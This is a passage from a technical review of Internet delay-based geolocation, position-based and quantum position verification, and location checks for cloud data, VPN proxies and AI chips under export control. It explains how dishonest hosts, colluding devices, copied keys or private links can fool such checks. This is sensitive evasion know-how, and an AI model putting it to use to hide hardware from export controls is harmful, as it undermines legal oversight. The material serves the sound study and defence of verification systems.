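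So for honest hosts, at least at universities, records were more accurate than timing, though records were much less accurate outside universities. When Padmanabhan and Subramanian tried GeoCluster on 181,246 addresses of customers of a business web-hosting service, it gave a location for only 77% of them, with a median error of 685 km. Many of these customers used large Internet providers whose addresses covered the whole country, or connected through a *proxy*, a machine that passes on traffic for others. Proxies also cause errors in timing, because a ping reaches only the proxy, and some America Online customers were thousands of kilometres from theirs.

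### Constraint-based geolocation

GeoPing can only return a place already on its list. *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues, 2004) removed this restriction by going back to overlapping discs. For ordinary Internet traffic, discs sized using the speed of light in glass fibre would contain the host but be far too large to be useful, so the paper's method, CBG, shrinks them using measurements between the landmarks.

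Each landmark pings all the others, which are at known distances. The results can be plotted with one point for each landmark pinged, with distance along the bottom and delay up the side. At the speed of light in glass fibre, a round trip takes at least 1 ms per 100 km of distance. Gueye and colleagues plot this minimum as a straight line through the origin, called the *baseline*, and real points lie above it. Earlier work drew a line through the middle of the points, which gives a typical distance for each delay, but many hosts are farther away than that. CBG uses the line that is as close as possible to the points while staying below all of them, called the landmark's *bestline*.

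In symbols, landmark $i$ has measured a delay $d_{ij}$ to each other landmark $j$, which is a distance $g_{ij}$ away. It looks for a slope $m_i$ and an intercept $b_i$ such that

$d_{ij} \ge m_i\, g_{ij} + b_i$ for every $j$

The slope can't be less than the baseline's, and the intercept can't be negative. Many lines meet these conditions. CBG takes the one with the smallest total vertical gap to the points,

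$\sum_{j \ne i} (d_{ij} - m_i\, g_{ij} - b_i)$

which is a linear programme, a standard kind of problem that a computer solves quickly. The intercept represents delay that is there at any distance, such as a slow connection at the landmark itself. A slope steeper than the baseline's represents detours that even the best routes make.

When the landmark then measures a delay $d$ to a target, it reads the distance off its own bestline:

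$\hat{g} = (d - b_i)/m_i$

For example, if a bestline has a slope of 0.015 ms per km and an intercept of 4 ms, a delay of 19 ms gives a disc with a radius of 1,000 km. The baseline would give a radius of 1,900 km and 3.6 times the area. CBG draws a disc around each landmark, finds the region where all the discs overlap, and uses the centre of that region as its point estimate. It can repeat the pings between landmarks from time to time to keep its bestlines up to date as the network changes.

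Gueye and colleagues tested CBG on two existing sets of delay measurements from the winter of 2002–03, one among 42 hosts in Western Europe and the other among 95 hosts in the US. They treated each host in turn as the target and the rest of its set as landmarks. The median error was 22 km in Western Europe and 95 km in the US. Their version of GeoPing had median errors of about 100 km and 150 km on the same data.

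When the question is which side of a border a host is on, the size of the region matters more than the error of its centre. In Western Europe, 80% of the regions were no larger than about 10,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 56 km. In the US, the figure was 100,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Portugal.

#### When the shrunken discs miss

A bestline summarises the routes between landmarks on a particular day, but a target may have a more direct route than any of them. Its reply then arrives sooner than the bestline allows for, and the landmark's disc is too small to include the target. If all the discs are too small, they may not overlap, and CBG gives no answer. If only some are too small, the discs can still overlap, but in a place where the target isn't, and there may be no sign of the error.

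Gueye and colleagues thought both cases unlikely, and in their tests the region contained the target for all 137 hosts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure, as they describe it, guaranteed that result. They computed each landmark's bestline once, from all the other hosts in the set, before treating any host as a target. The bestlines therefore already ran below the target's data points, and a line below a host's point can't place that host too near.

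*Octant* (Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer, 2007) tested CBG, which it calls GeoLim, on 51 hosts in North America. For about 30% of the hosts, there was no area where all the discs overlapped. Adding landmarks made this worse, because each one added another chance that an unusually good route would produce a disc that was too small.

Distance bounds based on the speed of light in a vacuum can't fail like this, but CBG assumes that the target's connection is no better than the landmarks' own. That assumption seems fair for a university web server but is dangerous for a chip whose owner could lease a fast, direct line.

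### Why delays are longer than the distance requires

CBG's largest regions were for hosts whose traffic all went through one distant point. In the European data, every other landmark measured about 5 ms more delay to Porto than to Lisbon, probably because all of Porto's traffic passed through the Lisbon area. A cable running in any direction from Lisbon could have added those 5 ms, so the region for Porto was a circle around Lisbon covering 57,000 square kilometres, or about two-thirds of the area of Portugal. In the US, hosts in Pullman, in eastern Washington state, and in Bozeman, Montana, had the same problem with Seattle. More landmarks on the far side of Lisbon or Seattle would not have helped, because their measurements would have included the same last stretch.

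Path inflation has two main causes. First, cables rarely run straight, since they go around mountains, follow roads and railways, and come ashore where there is a landing station. Second, the Internet consists of thousands of separately owned networks, and two of them exchange traffic only where they have a connection and an agreement to use it. A message between neighbours who use different providers may have to travel to another city to cross from one network to the other.

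In an extreme case reported by Wong and colleagues, traffic between home subscribers in Ithaca, New York, and Cornell University went through Syracuse, Brockport and New York City. It travelled about 1,300 km between points less than 1.6 km apart. If the replies took the same route back, the round trip took at least 13 ms in fibre, and the distance bound would have been 1,300 km. Padmanabhan and Subramanian found a route from Austin, Texas, to Kentucky that passed through California, New Jersey and Indiana, but such detours were unusual in their data. The vast majority of the paths they traced from three American cities were close in length to the straight-line distance. However, they could only add up the hops between routers whose locations they could identify, which tends to make a path look shorter.

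Other delays don't depend on the length of the route. Repeating the measurement removes most of the time spent in queues, but it doesn't remove delays that affect every message similarly, such as those from a telephone modem or satellite link on the last link to the host, or from a host that is always overloaded.

#### Four-ninths of the speed of light

Researchers often combine all of these effects into the rule of thumb that Internet messages cover straight-line distance at about 4/9 of the speed of light in a vacuum. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot note in *Location Verification on the Internet* (2014) that this ratio is called the "Speed of the Internet". This speed is about 133 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 67 km of distance. It is 2/3 of the speed of light in glass fibre, as we would see if every route were 1.5 times as long as the straight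 line and nothing else caused any delay.

| Signal speed | Distance for a 9 ms round trip |
|---|---|
| Vacuum | 1,350 km |
| Glass fibre (2/3) | 900 km |
| Rule of thumb (4/9) | 600 km |

Using the 4/9 figure shrinks the disc to about a fifth of its area at vacuum speed, but the figure describes ordinary routes, and signals cover distance faster on straighter ones. A host 800 km away needs only a nearly straight fibre, and no special technology, to reply in just over 8 ms. A verifier who used the 4/9 figure would conclude that the host was within about 540 km.

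Abdou and colleagues say that the speed also varies with the time of day, the region and the network. They cite an analysis of 19 million round-trip times from around the world, in which the distance between two hosts, their countries and the first part of their IP addresses predicted the delay only to within about 22 ms. At 4/9 of the speed of light, 22 ms of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of nearly 1,500 km.

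### Using routers and street addresses

If much of the uncertainty comes from the route, it makes sense to measure the route too. The traceroute tool lists the routers that a message passes through, and the landmark can ping each of them. Topology-based geolocation (TBG), from 2006, starts with safe discs at the speed of light in fibre. It then estimates the positions of the routers and the target together, looking for those that best fit the measured delays between them. If many landmarks reach the target through the same router, locating that router accounts for the detour they share. Wong and colleagues point out that the computation is slow and that, because it minimises the average error over the routers and the target together, it may move the target to a worse position to improve the fit for the routers.

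Wong and colleagues' system, Octant, locates routers one after another along the path and then uses them as extra landmarks. It also uses the city in a router's name, which was possible about half the time. When Wong and colleagues switched off Octant's features one by one, losing the routers reduced the accuracy of its point estimates the most.

Octant also uses the delay-distance points to set both a maximum and a minimum distance for each delay, whereas CBG sets only a maximum. A delay of 20 ms might mean that the target is at most 1,400 km away, and also at least 300 km away because no closer host took that long to reply during calibration. Each landmark then contributes a ring instead of a disc. The minimum distance can make the region much smaller, but it has no basis in physics. If anything slows a nearby host's replies, including the host's owner, the ring can exclude the host's true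 location.

To reduce this problem for hosts with slow connections, Octant estimates a fixed delay for each one, which Wong and colleagues call its *height*. Three landmarks are enough to show how this works. They ping each other, and for each pair Octant subtracts the time that a signal would need to cover the known distance. Suppose this leaves 6 ms between A and B, 8 ms between A and C, and 10 ms between B and C. If each leftover is the sum of two heights, then

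$a + b = 6, \quad a + c = 8, \quad b + c = 10$

and the heights are 2, 4 and 6 ms. Octant estimates the target's height in a similar way, and adjusts the rings to allow for it. The heights aren't purely delays at the last link, since any detour that affects all of a host's traffic, like Porto's, ends up in them too.

Octant gives each ring a weight, which falls exponentially as the delay gets longer, and adds up the weights where rings overlap. Its estimate is the area with the highest total weight. This prevents one bad ring from leaving no region, which one bad disc can do in CBG. Octant can also remove oceans and uninhabited land from the region.

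Wong and colleagues tested Octant on the same 51 North American hosts, which belonged to PlanetLab, a network of research machines. The median error was 35 km, against 143 km for CBG. With more than 15 landmarks, Octant's region contained the target over 90% of the time on average and was about half the size of CBG's. That is a good result for advertising, but in export control it would mean that up to one honest host in ten was outside the region Octant gave for it.

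Wang, Burgener and colleagues (2011), in *Towards Street-Level Client-Independent IP Geolocation*, reduced the median error to about 690 m by relying much more on outside information. Many businesses and universities host their web servers on site and list their street address on their website, so these servers can be used as existing landmarks. The method first narrows the target down to a region, then compares its delays with those of the web servers there and assigns it the address of the server that appears to be closest. Comparing delays over routes that mostly overlap cancels out many of the errors that affect a single delay. But the result can be precise only where a suitable web server is nearby, and it is only as trustworthy as the addresses on those websites.

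### What happened when others repeated the tests

Several of these methods have more than one published result because each new system had to be compared with earlier ones, and the medians vary a good deal.

| Test hosts | GeoPing | CBG | Octant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 US university servers (2001) | 382 km | | |
| 95 US hosts (2004) | about 150 km | 95 km | |
| 42 Western European hosts (2004) | about 100 km | 22 km | |
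| 51 North American PlanetLab hosts (2007) | 109 km | 143 km | 35 km |
| 53 North American traceroute servers (2007) | 249 km | 90 km | 40 km |

CBG's median error ranges from 22 km to 143 km, and GeoPing's from about 100 km to 382 km. GeoPing was more accurate than CBG on the PlanetLab hosts but much less accurate on the traceroute servers (public machines that run traceroute for anyone who asks), where it had 32 landmarks instead of about 50. Median error thus depends on the hosts and landmarks as well as the method, so it would be a mistake to apply any of these figures to AI data centres.

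The test hosts were also easier to locate than most. Many were at universities with excellent connections, and all were in North America or Western Europe. Researchers need hosts whose true locations they know, and such hosts tend to be well run. Wong and colleagues discarded traceroute servers whose stated locations broke the speed-of-light limit or disagreed with a commercial database. Stated locations were often wrong, so this was reasonable, but it may also have removed some correctly labelled hosts that were hard to locate.

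A Stanford networking class repeated the CBG work in 2018 and, according to Gueye and colleagues' publication page, replicated the results.

*Replication* (2023) could not reproduce the more ambitious claims. It tested two techniques, one that was supposed to give street-level accuracy and one that was supposed to locate millions of addresses with a few hundred landmarks. The tests used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices that volunteers host, and neither technique achieved its original result on the Internet of 2023. The paper argues that the impressive older figures are a central reason why, after almost twenty years of research, there was still no accurate, complete and current public dataset of IP locations. The 690 m figure and the medians from 2001 to 2007 are therefore best read as historical results.

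### The tail of the distribution

The median error doesn't show how large the errors above it are. In Western Europe, CBG had a median error of 22 km but a mean of 78 km, because some errors were very large. One host in five was off by more than 134 km. If 1,000 chips at their declared locations had the same distribution of errors, about 200 of them would appear more than 134 km away from those locations, and near a border many of those errors would cause false alarms.

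The largest errors that Wong and colleagues measured on the PlanetLab hosts are more striking:

| Method | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Octant | 35 km | 278 km |
| CBG | 143 km | 620 km |
| GeoPing | 109 km | 1,724 km |
| Router names | 156 km | 4,360 km |

GeoPing has a lower median error than CBG here, but its largest error is nearly three times as large. The test covered only 51 hosts, and a test on 5,000 would probably have found larger errors. These errors also occurred by accident, whereas someone hiding a chip would look for the conditions that produce the largest ones, so the typical error for a random host matters even less.

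### Landmarks close to the target

The most reliable way to shorten the tail is to have a landmark nearby. Suppose that every route is twice as long as the straight line and that other delays add half a millisecond to the round trip. A landmark 30 km from the target then measures a round trip of 1.1 ms, which gives a bound of 110 km at glass-fibre speed, 80 km too large. A landmark 1,500 km away measures 30.5 ms, which gives a bound of 3,050 km, 1,550 km too large. A nearby landmark doesn't need a clever calibration, and its bound is often still useful when calculated with the speed of light in a vacuum, which here would raise it only to 165 km.

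Hu, Heidemann and Pradkin (2012), in *Towards Geolocation of Millions of IP Addresses*, found that when there are many landmarks to choose from, their distance from the target affects accuracy most. This explains why simple methods such as Shortest Ping, which places the target at the landmark with the lowest round-trip time, can do well.

Adding landmarks gives diminishing returns. In tests by Gueye and colleagues, the error levelled off at around 30 landmarks, for both Western Europe and the much larger US. Octant did nearly as well with 15 landmarks as with 50, partly because it could also use routers. More landmarks also mean more pings, and the volume of pings is the main obstacle to covering the whole Internet. Hu and colleagues therefore choose a few good landmarks for each target. A verifier checking a chip can choose more easily, because the owner has claimed a location and the verifier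 can start with the landmarks closest to it.

A landmark has to be close to the host along the network. One in Porto helps with a host in Porto only if the two exchange traffic locally. If their networks meet in Lisbon, both messages travel to Lisbon and back, and the landmark is no more useful than one in Lisbon. Gueye and colleagues warned against assuming that their results would hold in less well-connected regions, and IAPS's delays between Seoul and Shanghai show how far off those results could be.

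## The proof that colluding devices can fake a position (from 2009)

Nearby landmarks make an honest host easier to locate, but a dishonest prover may have accomplices near the landmarks too. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) studied this problem in *Position Based Cryptography* by asking whether a device can prove where it is with its position as its only credential. Bank customers already accept position as a credential when they trust the person behind the bullet-proof window without asking for identification. *Position-based cryptography* would make this possible at a distance. For example, the Pentagon could send a message that only someone inside a particular base in South Korea could read, even if an enemy had stolen the base's keys.

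Chandran and colleagues proved that no protocol using ordinary data can distinguish an honest device at the claimed position from a group of colluding devices around it if the prover has no secret that the colluders lack.

### Two colluders on a line

Suppose two verifiers are 600 km apart and a prover claims to be at the midpoint. If each verifier ran its own distance check, two accomplices could pass by each answering the verifier nearer to them. So each verifier instead sends half of a challenge, timed so that both halves reach the midpoint together, and the correct reply depends on both halves. Each verifier then expects the reply as soon as light could carry it from the midpoint.

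Two colluders, each 150 km from the midpoint on opposite sides, can still pass:

| Time | Honest prover at the midpoint | Two colluders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The verifiers send the two halves | The verifiers send the two halves |
| 0.5 ms | | Each colluder intercepts the nearer verifier's half, keeps a copy and forwards another to its partner |
| 1 ms | Receives both halves and replies | |
| 1.5 ms | | Each colluder receives the missing half and sends the reply to the nearer verifier |
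| 2 ms | The reply reaches both verifiers | The replies reach both verifiers |

The colluders receive the full challenge half a millisecond later than an honest prover would, but their replies take half a millisecond less to arrive.

The general proof uses the same trade in three dimensions. The colluders sit on a sphere around the claimed position, small enough that every verifier is outside it, with one colluder wherever a straight line from a verifier to the centre crosses the sphere. Light takes time $\alpha$ to travel from the sphere to the centre, so each colluder intercepts its verifier's messages $\alpha$ before they would have reached the centre. It sends a copy to every other colluder, timed so that all the colluders, including itself, have the message exactly $2\alpha$ after the interception. This is always possible because light never needs more than $2\alpha$ to travel between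 two points on the sphere.

Every colluder then receives what an honest prover would have received, in the same order, but $\alpha$ later. It runs the honest prover's program and replies from a place $\alpha$ closer to its verifier. If the program needs random numbers, the colluders can agree on them in advance.

It's hard to see how a design change could stop this. Extra rounds only give the colluders more messages to copy, and an extra verifier requires at most one extra colluder. Stronger cryptography doesn't help because the colluders compute only what the honest prover would. Chandran and colleagues also found attacks on schemes with hidden or moving verifiers that work in the common case where the prover learns whether it passed.

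### Where the colluders have to be

Colluders can't send signals faster than light, so they can fake a position only from within a limited region, which Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*. A useful colluder must be able to receive a message from one verifier and get a reply to the other before the deadline, so its distances from the two verifiers can't add up to more than light can travel in that time. The points that meet this condition fill an ellipsoid with the verifiers at its foci.

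Light can travel 600 km within the example's 2 ms deadline, so the colluders must be exactly on the line between the verifiers. If the verifiers allow 3 ms because real equipment is slower, the ellipsoid becomes 900 km long and extends 150 km beyond each verifier.

A prover without accomplices would have to be within 450 km of both verifiers, in a region 300 km wide along the same line. Collusion makes the region three times as wide, but it doesn't let a group of devices on another continent pass.

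### Messages too long to store

The attack works because the colluders can copy every message, so Chandran and colleagues looked for a message that nobody can copy in full. In their protocol for a prover on a line, one verifier broadcasts a random string that is too long and passes too quickly for anyone to store in full. The other verifier sends a short key that determines which bits of the string the prover must return. The string and the key reach the claimed position at the same time, so an honest prover there can pick out those bits as they pass and send them back to the first verifier.

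A colluder on the side of the verifier that sends the string sees it before getting the key, so it doesn't yet know which bits to keep. A colluder on the other side gets the key early but receives the string too late to answer on time. If the colluders store 90% of the bits and guess the rest, they get 95% of the requested bits right on average, so the chance of returning 400 correct bits is about one in 800 million. The proof also covers colluders who store a cleverer summary of the string, as long as they store less in total than a fixed limit. In three dimensions the protocol needs four verifiers, with the prover inside the tetrahedron they form.

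Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2010), in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, concede that the assumption of limited storage is relatively hard to justify in practice. It is especially hard to justify for a data centre owner. A 10-gigabit-per-second link delivers 1.25 gigabytes in a second, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues (2017), in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity*, point out that the security proofs also assume limits on what colluders can compute from their combined inputs, and connect removing those limits to a long-standing open problem.

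### Messages that can't be copied

A message encoded in quantum states can be impossible to copy, however much storage the colluders have. A photon can carry one bit in its polarisation, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. The sender first chooses a *basis*, either the horizontal and vertical directions or the two diagonals, and then uses one direction for 0 and the other for 1. A receiver who measures in the same basis reads the bit correctly, but measuring in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original information. Under the no-cloning theorem, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown photon state to measure later.

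In a simple version of *quantum position verification*, one verifier sends such a photon and the other sends the name of the basis, timed so that both reach the claimed position together. The prover measures the photon in that basis and returns the bit to both verifiers. A colluding device that intercepts the photon doesn't yet know the basis. If it measures immediately, it may choose the wrong basis. If it waits to learn the basis, its answer reaches the far verifier too late, and if it forwards the photon to its partner, the partner's answer reaches the near verifier too late.

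This reasoning holds for colluders who share no *entanglement*, a quantum link between particles that makes their measurement results correlate more strongly than classical physics allows. Buhrman and colleagues proved that such colluders pass each round with a probability of at most about 0.89. Their chance of passing all of 100 rounds is less than one in 100,000.

With one entangled pair of particles per round, the colluders always pass. The colluder with the photon uses the pair to *teleport* the photon's state to its partner. The state appears in the partner's particle at once but may be altered, and the partner needs two ordinary bits from the first colluder to know how it was altered. In this scheme, the alteration can only flip the bit that the partner reads, so the partner can measure in the correct basis without waiting. The colluders exchange one message in each direction, and both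 work out the right answer in time.

Buhrman and colleagues then showed that colluders with enough entanglement can break every scheme of this kind. Their attack teleports quantum states back and forth many times, and the entanglement it uses grows doubly exponentially with the size of the quantum system. Beigi and König soon reduced this to exponential growth. Attacks on all but small systems still needed an enormous amount of entanglement, so researchers turned to designing schemes that take a large amount to break.

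#### How expensive an attack can be

Ordinary bits are much easier to handle than entangled particles. *A single-qubit position verification protocol that is secure against multi-qubit attacks* (Bluhm, Christandl and Speelman, 2022) presents a protocol that uses this difference. The verifiers send $n$ ordinary bits in total and one *qubit*, the quantum unit of information that a photon's polarisation can carry. The prover needs all the bits to know what to do with the qubit. An honest prover handles only one qubit, but colluders need a number of entangled pairs that grows in proportion to $n$.

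Researchers had hoped that some schemes would require more entanglement to attack. In *f-routing*, the prover computes a function of the verifiers' bits to decide which verifier should get the qubit back. The known attack that worked for every function needed exponentially many entangled pairs. *Linear entanglement suffices for $f$-routing* (November 2026) proved that a number proportional to $n$ is enough for every function, although the colluders have to exchange long messages.

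Two other approaches change the assumptions. *Quantum position verification in the random oracle model* (Unruh, 2014) sets no limit on storage or entanglement, but treats a hash function as perfectly random and limits how often colluders can compute it. In *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026), a verifier asks for the qubit back at a random moment. The colluders must be ready at every possible moment, and each one uses up entanglement. If the verifiers could choose any instant in a continuous interval, no finite amount of entanglement would be enough. Real clocks distinguish only finitely many instants, so an attack remains possible, but it takes far more resources than the honest parties need for the check.

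### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

A partial demonstration with single photons in 2025 gave no security against colluders who share entanglement, according to *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* by Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (2026). Three fuller demonstrations followed in 2026. Kavuri and colleagues ran one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kon and colleagues, who work at the bank JPMorganChase and the quantum-networking company Qunnect, ran another. A Chinese group, Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026), reported the third in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*.

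| Experiment | Distance | Result | What the colluders are assumed to lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavuri and colleagues | Verifiers 195 m apart | 326 of 335 runs passed, at 2 or 4 minutes each | More than very weak entanglement at the start of each trial |
| Fan-Yuan and colleagues | Verifiers about 2 km apart | Position to within 75 m in a few seconds | 10 million perfect entangled pairs per second |
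| Kon and colleagues | Prover about 60 m away | Passed with 22 minutes of data | The ability to vary their attack between rounds, or to query the function that sets the basis without limit |

Fan-Yuan and colleagues had to remove nearly all delay to reach 75 m. They sent the ordinary bits through hollow-core fibre and stored the answer to every possible 40-bit challenge in a memory of $2^{40}$ bits so the prover could look it up. The remaining delay was at most 248 nanoseconds, in which light travels 74 m. They estimate that an attack would need more than a hundred times the entanglement that current equipment can supply.

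The verifiers in the NIST experiment don't have to trust the quantum equipment, because they check the strength of the correlations themselves. The experiment confined the prover to a volume 4.5 times smaller than a classical check with the same delays could enforce against colluders. But each verifier sent a challenge of only one bit, and colluders could have broken the scheme with two entangled pairs like those the experiment's own source produced. Kavuri and colleagues show that colluders would need more entanglement if the challenges were longer.

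These distances are tiny compared with those between landmark servers, and longer optical fibres lose more photons. *Using Quantum Physics to Ensure Person’s Location* (gHale, 2026) reports that Scott Glancy, a NIST physicist who worked on the experiment, thinks practical use may be more than a decade away. Kon and colleagues mention export controls as a possible application, but AI chips have no equipment for measuring single photons. A separate unit in the same rack could do it, but the check would then establish only where that unit is, not whether the chip is still beside it.

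### If the device holds a secret key

The 2009 theorem covers provers whose only credential is their position. The colluders succeed because each can run the honest prover's program. They can't do this if the timed reply depends on a secret key that exists only inside one chip. They can still forward the challenge to the chip and wait for its answer, but that takes at least as long as light's round trip to the chip.

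In the example with a 3 ms deadline, the chip with the only key must be within 450 km of both verifiers, whatever its accomplices do. That region is again 300 km wide along the line, instead of the 900 km available to colluders who need no key.

Chandran and colleagues acknowledge this exception, noting that verifiers could avoid the problem by giving each prover tamper-proof hardware that contains a secret and can't be cloned. Kent (2010), in *Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data*, likewise shows that secure position checks are possible if the device can keep data secret from the adversary. In Kent's protocol, the device and a verifier use quantum communication to keep generating new key material. Attestation for AI chips uses a signing key instead and needs no quantum equipment, but the chip must still keep that key secret.

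Once someone copies the key, the theorem applies in full. Colluders with copies can place themselves around the claimed position and send valid replies on time. Adding landmark servers or redesigning the exchange of ordinary messages can't prevent this. The same is true of terrorist fraud, in which the key stays in the chip but accomplices get everything they need to answer.

A chip smuggler with a copied key would rarely need colluding devices, since one computer at the claimed site is usually enough. They become useful when the smuggler can't put a device at the claimed site, for example because it is guarded.

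## Checking hosts and landmarks that may lie (2010 to 2024)

A host can mislead GeoPing, CBG and Octant without colluding devices or a copied key. Abdou (2018), among others, showed in *Internet Location Verification* that owners can evade such methods by manipulating the delays that landmarks observe. Many later methods test whether the delays fit a location that the owner claims.

### Why delay can move an estimate but not a bound

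Suppose landmark B is 1,000 km due east of landmark A, and a host is on the line between them, 200 km from A. At the rule-of-thumb speed of 67 km per millisecond of round-trip time, A measures 3 ms and B measures 12 ms. If the host delays only its replies to A, by 6 ms, A measures 9 ms and converts this to 600 km, while B still gets 800 km. Since 600, 800 and 1,000 are the sides of a right-angled triangle, one point north of the line and another south of it fit both distances exactly. Each point is about 500 km from the host, and nothing in the measurements shows that the estimate is wrong.

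If the distance bound assumes glass-fibre speed, the same 6 ms increases the radius of A's disc from 300 km to 900 km. The verifier can no longer rule out the false location, but the true one is still inside the disc. A calibrated disc like CBG's may not contain the true location if the host's connection is unusually fast.

A host can't shorten its delays if a correct reply depends on an unpredictable challenge. The owner can therefore imitate only places that are farther from the landmarks than the host is. It helps to have landmarks on all sides of the claimed location, because a host anywhere else is then farther from at least one landmark than the claimed location is, and that landmark will measure too long a delay.

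### Data in the cloud

Companies that store data for others have a commercial reason to lie about its location, because a customer may be legally required to keep data in one country while storage is cheaper in another. *A Position Paper on Data Sovereignty* (Peterson, Gondree and Beverly, 2011) defined the problem as checking the stored data's authenticity and location together. Locating the company's server isn't enough, since the server could fetch the data from somewhere else.

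In *Geolocation of Data in the Cloud* (2013), Mark Gondree and Zachary Peterson combined delay measurements from landmarks with a *proof of data possession*. In a typical proof, the customer uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block of a file, then uploads the blocks with their tags. The verifier later requests randomly chosen blocks and their tags. If the responding site is missing a tenth of the blocks, it has about a 0.5% chance of holding all of 50 randomly chosen ones. The response time then limits how far away the data can be.

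Gondree and Peterson assumed that the provider's remote sites have no private network much better than the public Internet. Suppose the provider has a machine at the claimed site, right next to a landmark, but keeps the data 600 km away. Fetching a block over ordinary Internet routes adds about 9 ms, which a landmark calibrated on such routes correctly converts to 600 km. Fetching it over a nearly straight private fibre adds only 6 ms, which the landmark converts to 400 km, so the data falls outside the landmark's disc. A bound based on the speed of light in fibre would still include the data, without needing the assumption. The assumption is weakest for the largest cloud companies, which run their own networks between data centres.

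Anyone who has data can copy it, so a quick, correct answer shows that one copy is nearby but doesn't rule out others abroad. The same check would be more informative for a chip whose key never leaves it, because such a chip can be in only one place.

### Client Presence Verification

In *CPV* (2015), Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot designed Client Presence Verification (CPV) for websites that restrict streaming, gambling, voting or logins to certain places. CPV tests whether the user's device is inside a triangle formed by three landmarks around the claimed location. They assume that the user fully controls the device and can use a VPN or manipulate delays, but doesn't control any of the landmarks.

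#### Measuring one direction at a time

Internet traffic is often faster in one direction than the other. Between two of the landmarks, about 950 km apart, the median delay was 30 ms one way and 16 ms the other. The shorter delay is probably a better guide to distance, and halving the round-trip time would hide it. But the landmarks can't simply ask the device when a message arrived, because it might lie. CPV gets around this as follows:

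1. A landmark sends the device a signed message containing the current time.
2. The device immediately forwards the message to all three landmarks.
3. Each landmark subtracts the time in the message from the time at which it received it. (The landmarks synchronise their clocks with each other.)
4. The other two landmarks take their turns.

For each pair of landmarks, this gives the total delay from one landmark to the device and on to the other, in both directions. CPV keeps the shorter total. If the three totals are 7, 8 and 9 ms, then

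$x_1 + x_2 = 7, \quad x_1 + x_3 = 8, \quad x_2 + x_3 = 9$

and the delays between the device and the landmarks are 3, 4 and 5 ms. The landmarks measure the delays between themselves directly.

#### The triangle test

CPV treats the delays as lengths and calculates the areas of four triangles. One has the three landmarks as its corners, and each of the other three has the device and two landmarks as its corners. Those three exactly fill the landmarks' triangle if the device is inside it, but their total area is larger than that triangle's if the device is outside.

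For example, suppose three landmarks are 20 ms from each other and the device is in the middle, 11.5 ms from each. The three smaller triangles that the device forms with each pair of landmarks have a total area of 173 square milliseconds, the same as the landmarks' own triangle. If a slow connection adds 3 ms to each of the device's delays, the total rises to about 317, and the device seems to be outside the landmarks' triangle. Extra delay therefore tends to cause false alarms.

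The device passes a round if the two areas differ by no more than a set tolerance and its distance from each landmark is no greater than that landmark's distance from the farther of the other two. Every point inside the triangle meets the second condition. If one delay is longer than the other two in its triangle combined, the delays can't form a triangle, so CPV tries again with half the round-trip times. It counts the round as a failure if those can't form a triangle either. After many rounds, CPV accepts the claim if the share of passes reaches a threshold.

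Abdou and colleagues prove that, on a flat map, a device outside the triangle can't use added delay to appear inside it. To appear inside, the device would have to reduce its total distance to at least one pair of landmarks, and added delay can only increase these totals. Added delay can still distort the individual delays. If the third total in the example rises from 9 to 13 ms, the solution becomes 1, 6 and 7 ms, which makes the first delay look shorter than it is. The proof still holds because it relies on the totals.

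However, the proof is about distances, and CPV measures delays. A device could have total delays short enough to pass from outside if its connections to the landmarks were much more direct than their connections to each other. So if the owner has a private network, CPV has the same weakness as the cloud-data check.

#### The PlanetLab experiment

Abdou and colleagues tested CPV in April 2013 on 80 PlanetLab machines in the US and Canada. They chose 34 triangles with areas from about 32,000 square kilometres (roughly the size of Maryland) to about 500,000 (roughly the size of Spain). For each triangle, all the other machines claimed to be at its centre. This gave 2,447 tests of 600 rounds each. In 146 of them, the machine really was inside the triangle.

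CPV rejected about 12 to 13% of the honest machines and accepted about 7 to 9% of the machines outside (the figures in the paper vary slightly). Many of the errors involved machines near an edge. When Abdou and colleagues excluded honest machines within a tenth of a side's length from that side, these error rates fell to about 2% and 1%. CPV also rejected 97% of false claims from machines more than 200 km from the claimed location.

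They tuned each triangle's tolerance and threshold on the same machines they used to count errors, with only about four honest machines per triangle on average. Error rates would probably be higher for new machines.

The false claims came from ordinary research machines that answered promptly. None of them manipulated its delays or used a private link, so CPV's resistance to manipulation rests on the geometric proof. CPV also doesn't tie the reply to a secret key in the device. Abdou and colleagues note that someone could build a machine to answer from inside the triangle, and suggest a computational puzzle as a countermeasure. Attestation would deal with this more directly for a chip.

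### Commercial proxies in the wrong country

VPN providers advertise servers in many countries, and their customers can't easily check where those servers are. Zachary Weinberg, a graduate researcher at Carnegie Mellon, was using such servers to find out which websites people in other countries could see. According to the university, a server supposedly in Saudi Arabia didn't show the block page that appears when people there visit gambling sites, and the server was actually in a data centre in Germany.

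*How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) checked 2,269 proxy servers from seven providers, which claimed that the servers were in 222 countries and territories. One provider advertised servers in all but seven of the world's sovereign states, and its list included North Korea and Vatican City.

#### Timing through a proxy

About 90% of the proxy servers ignored pings, and the researchers couldn't run their own software on them, so they could only send traffic through them. From a computer in Frankfurt, they opened connections through each proxy to landmarks at known places. The time for each connection, $B$, included the round trip from Frankfurt to the proxy and the round trip from the proxy to the landmark.

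To find the part to subtract, the computer connected to itself through the proxy, so the signal made the round trip between Frankfurt and the proxy twice. For the proxies that also answered direct pings, the direct round-trip time was about 0.49 times this longer one, $C$. The round-trip time from proxy to landmark was therefore

$A = B - 0.49\,C$

If $B$ is 70 ms and $C$ is 40 ms, $A$ is about 50 ms. Subtracting too much makes the disc too small, as it does with a chip's processing time.

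The computer first timed connections to three RIPE Atlas landmarks on each continent to find the right continent, and then to 25 more on that continent.

#### A simple method worked best

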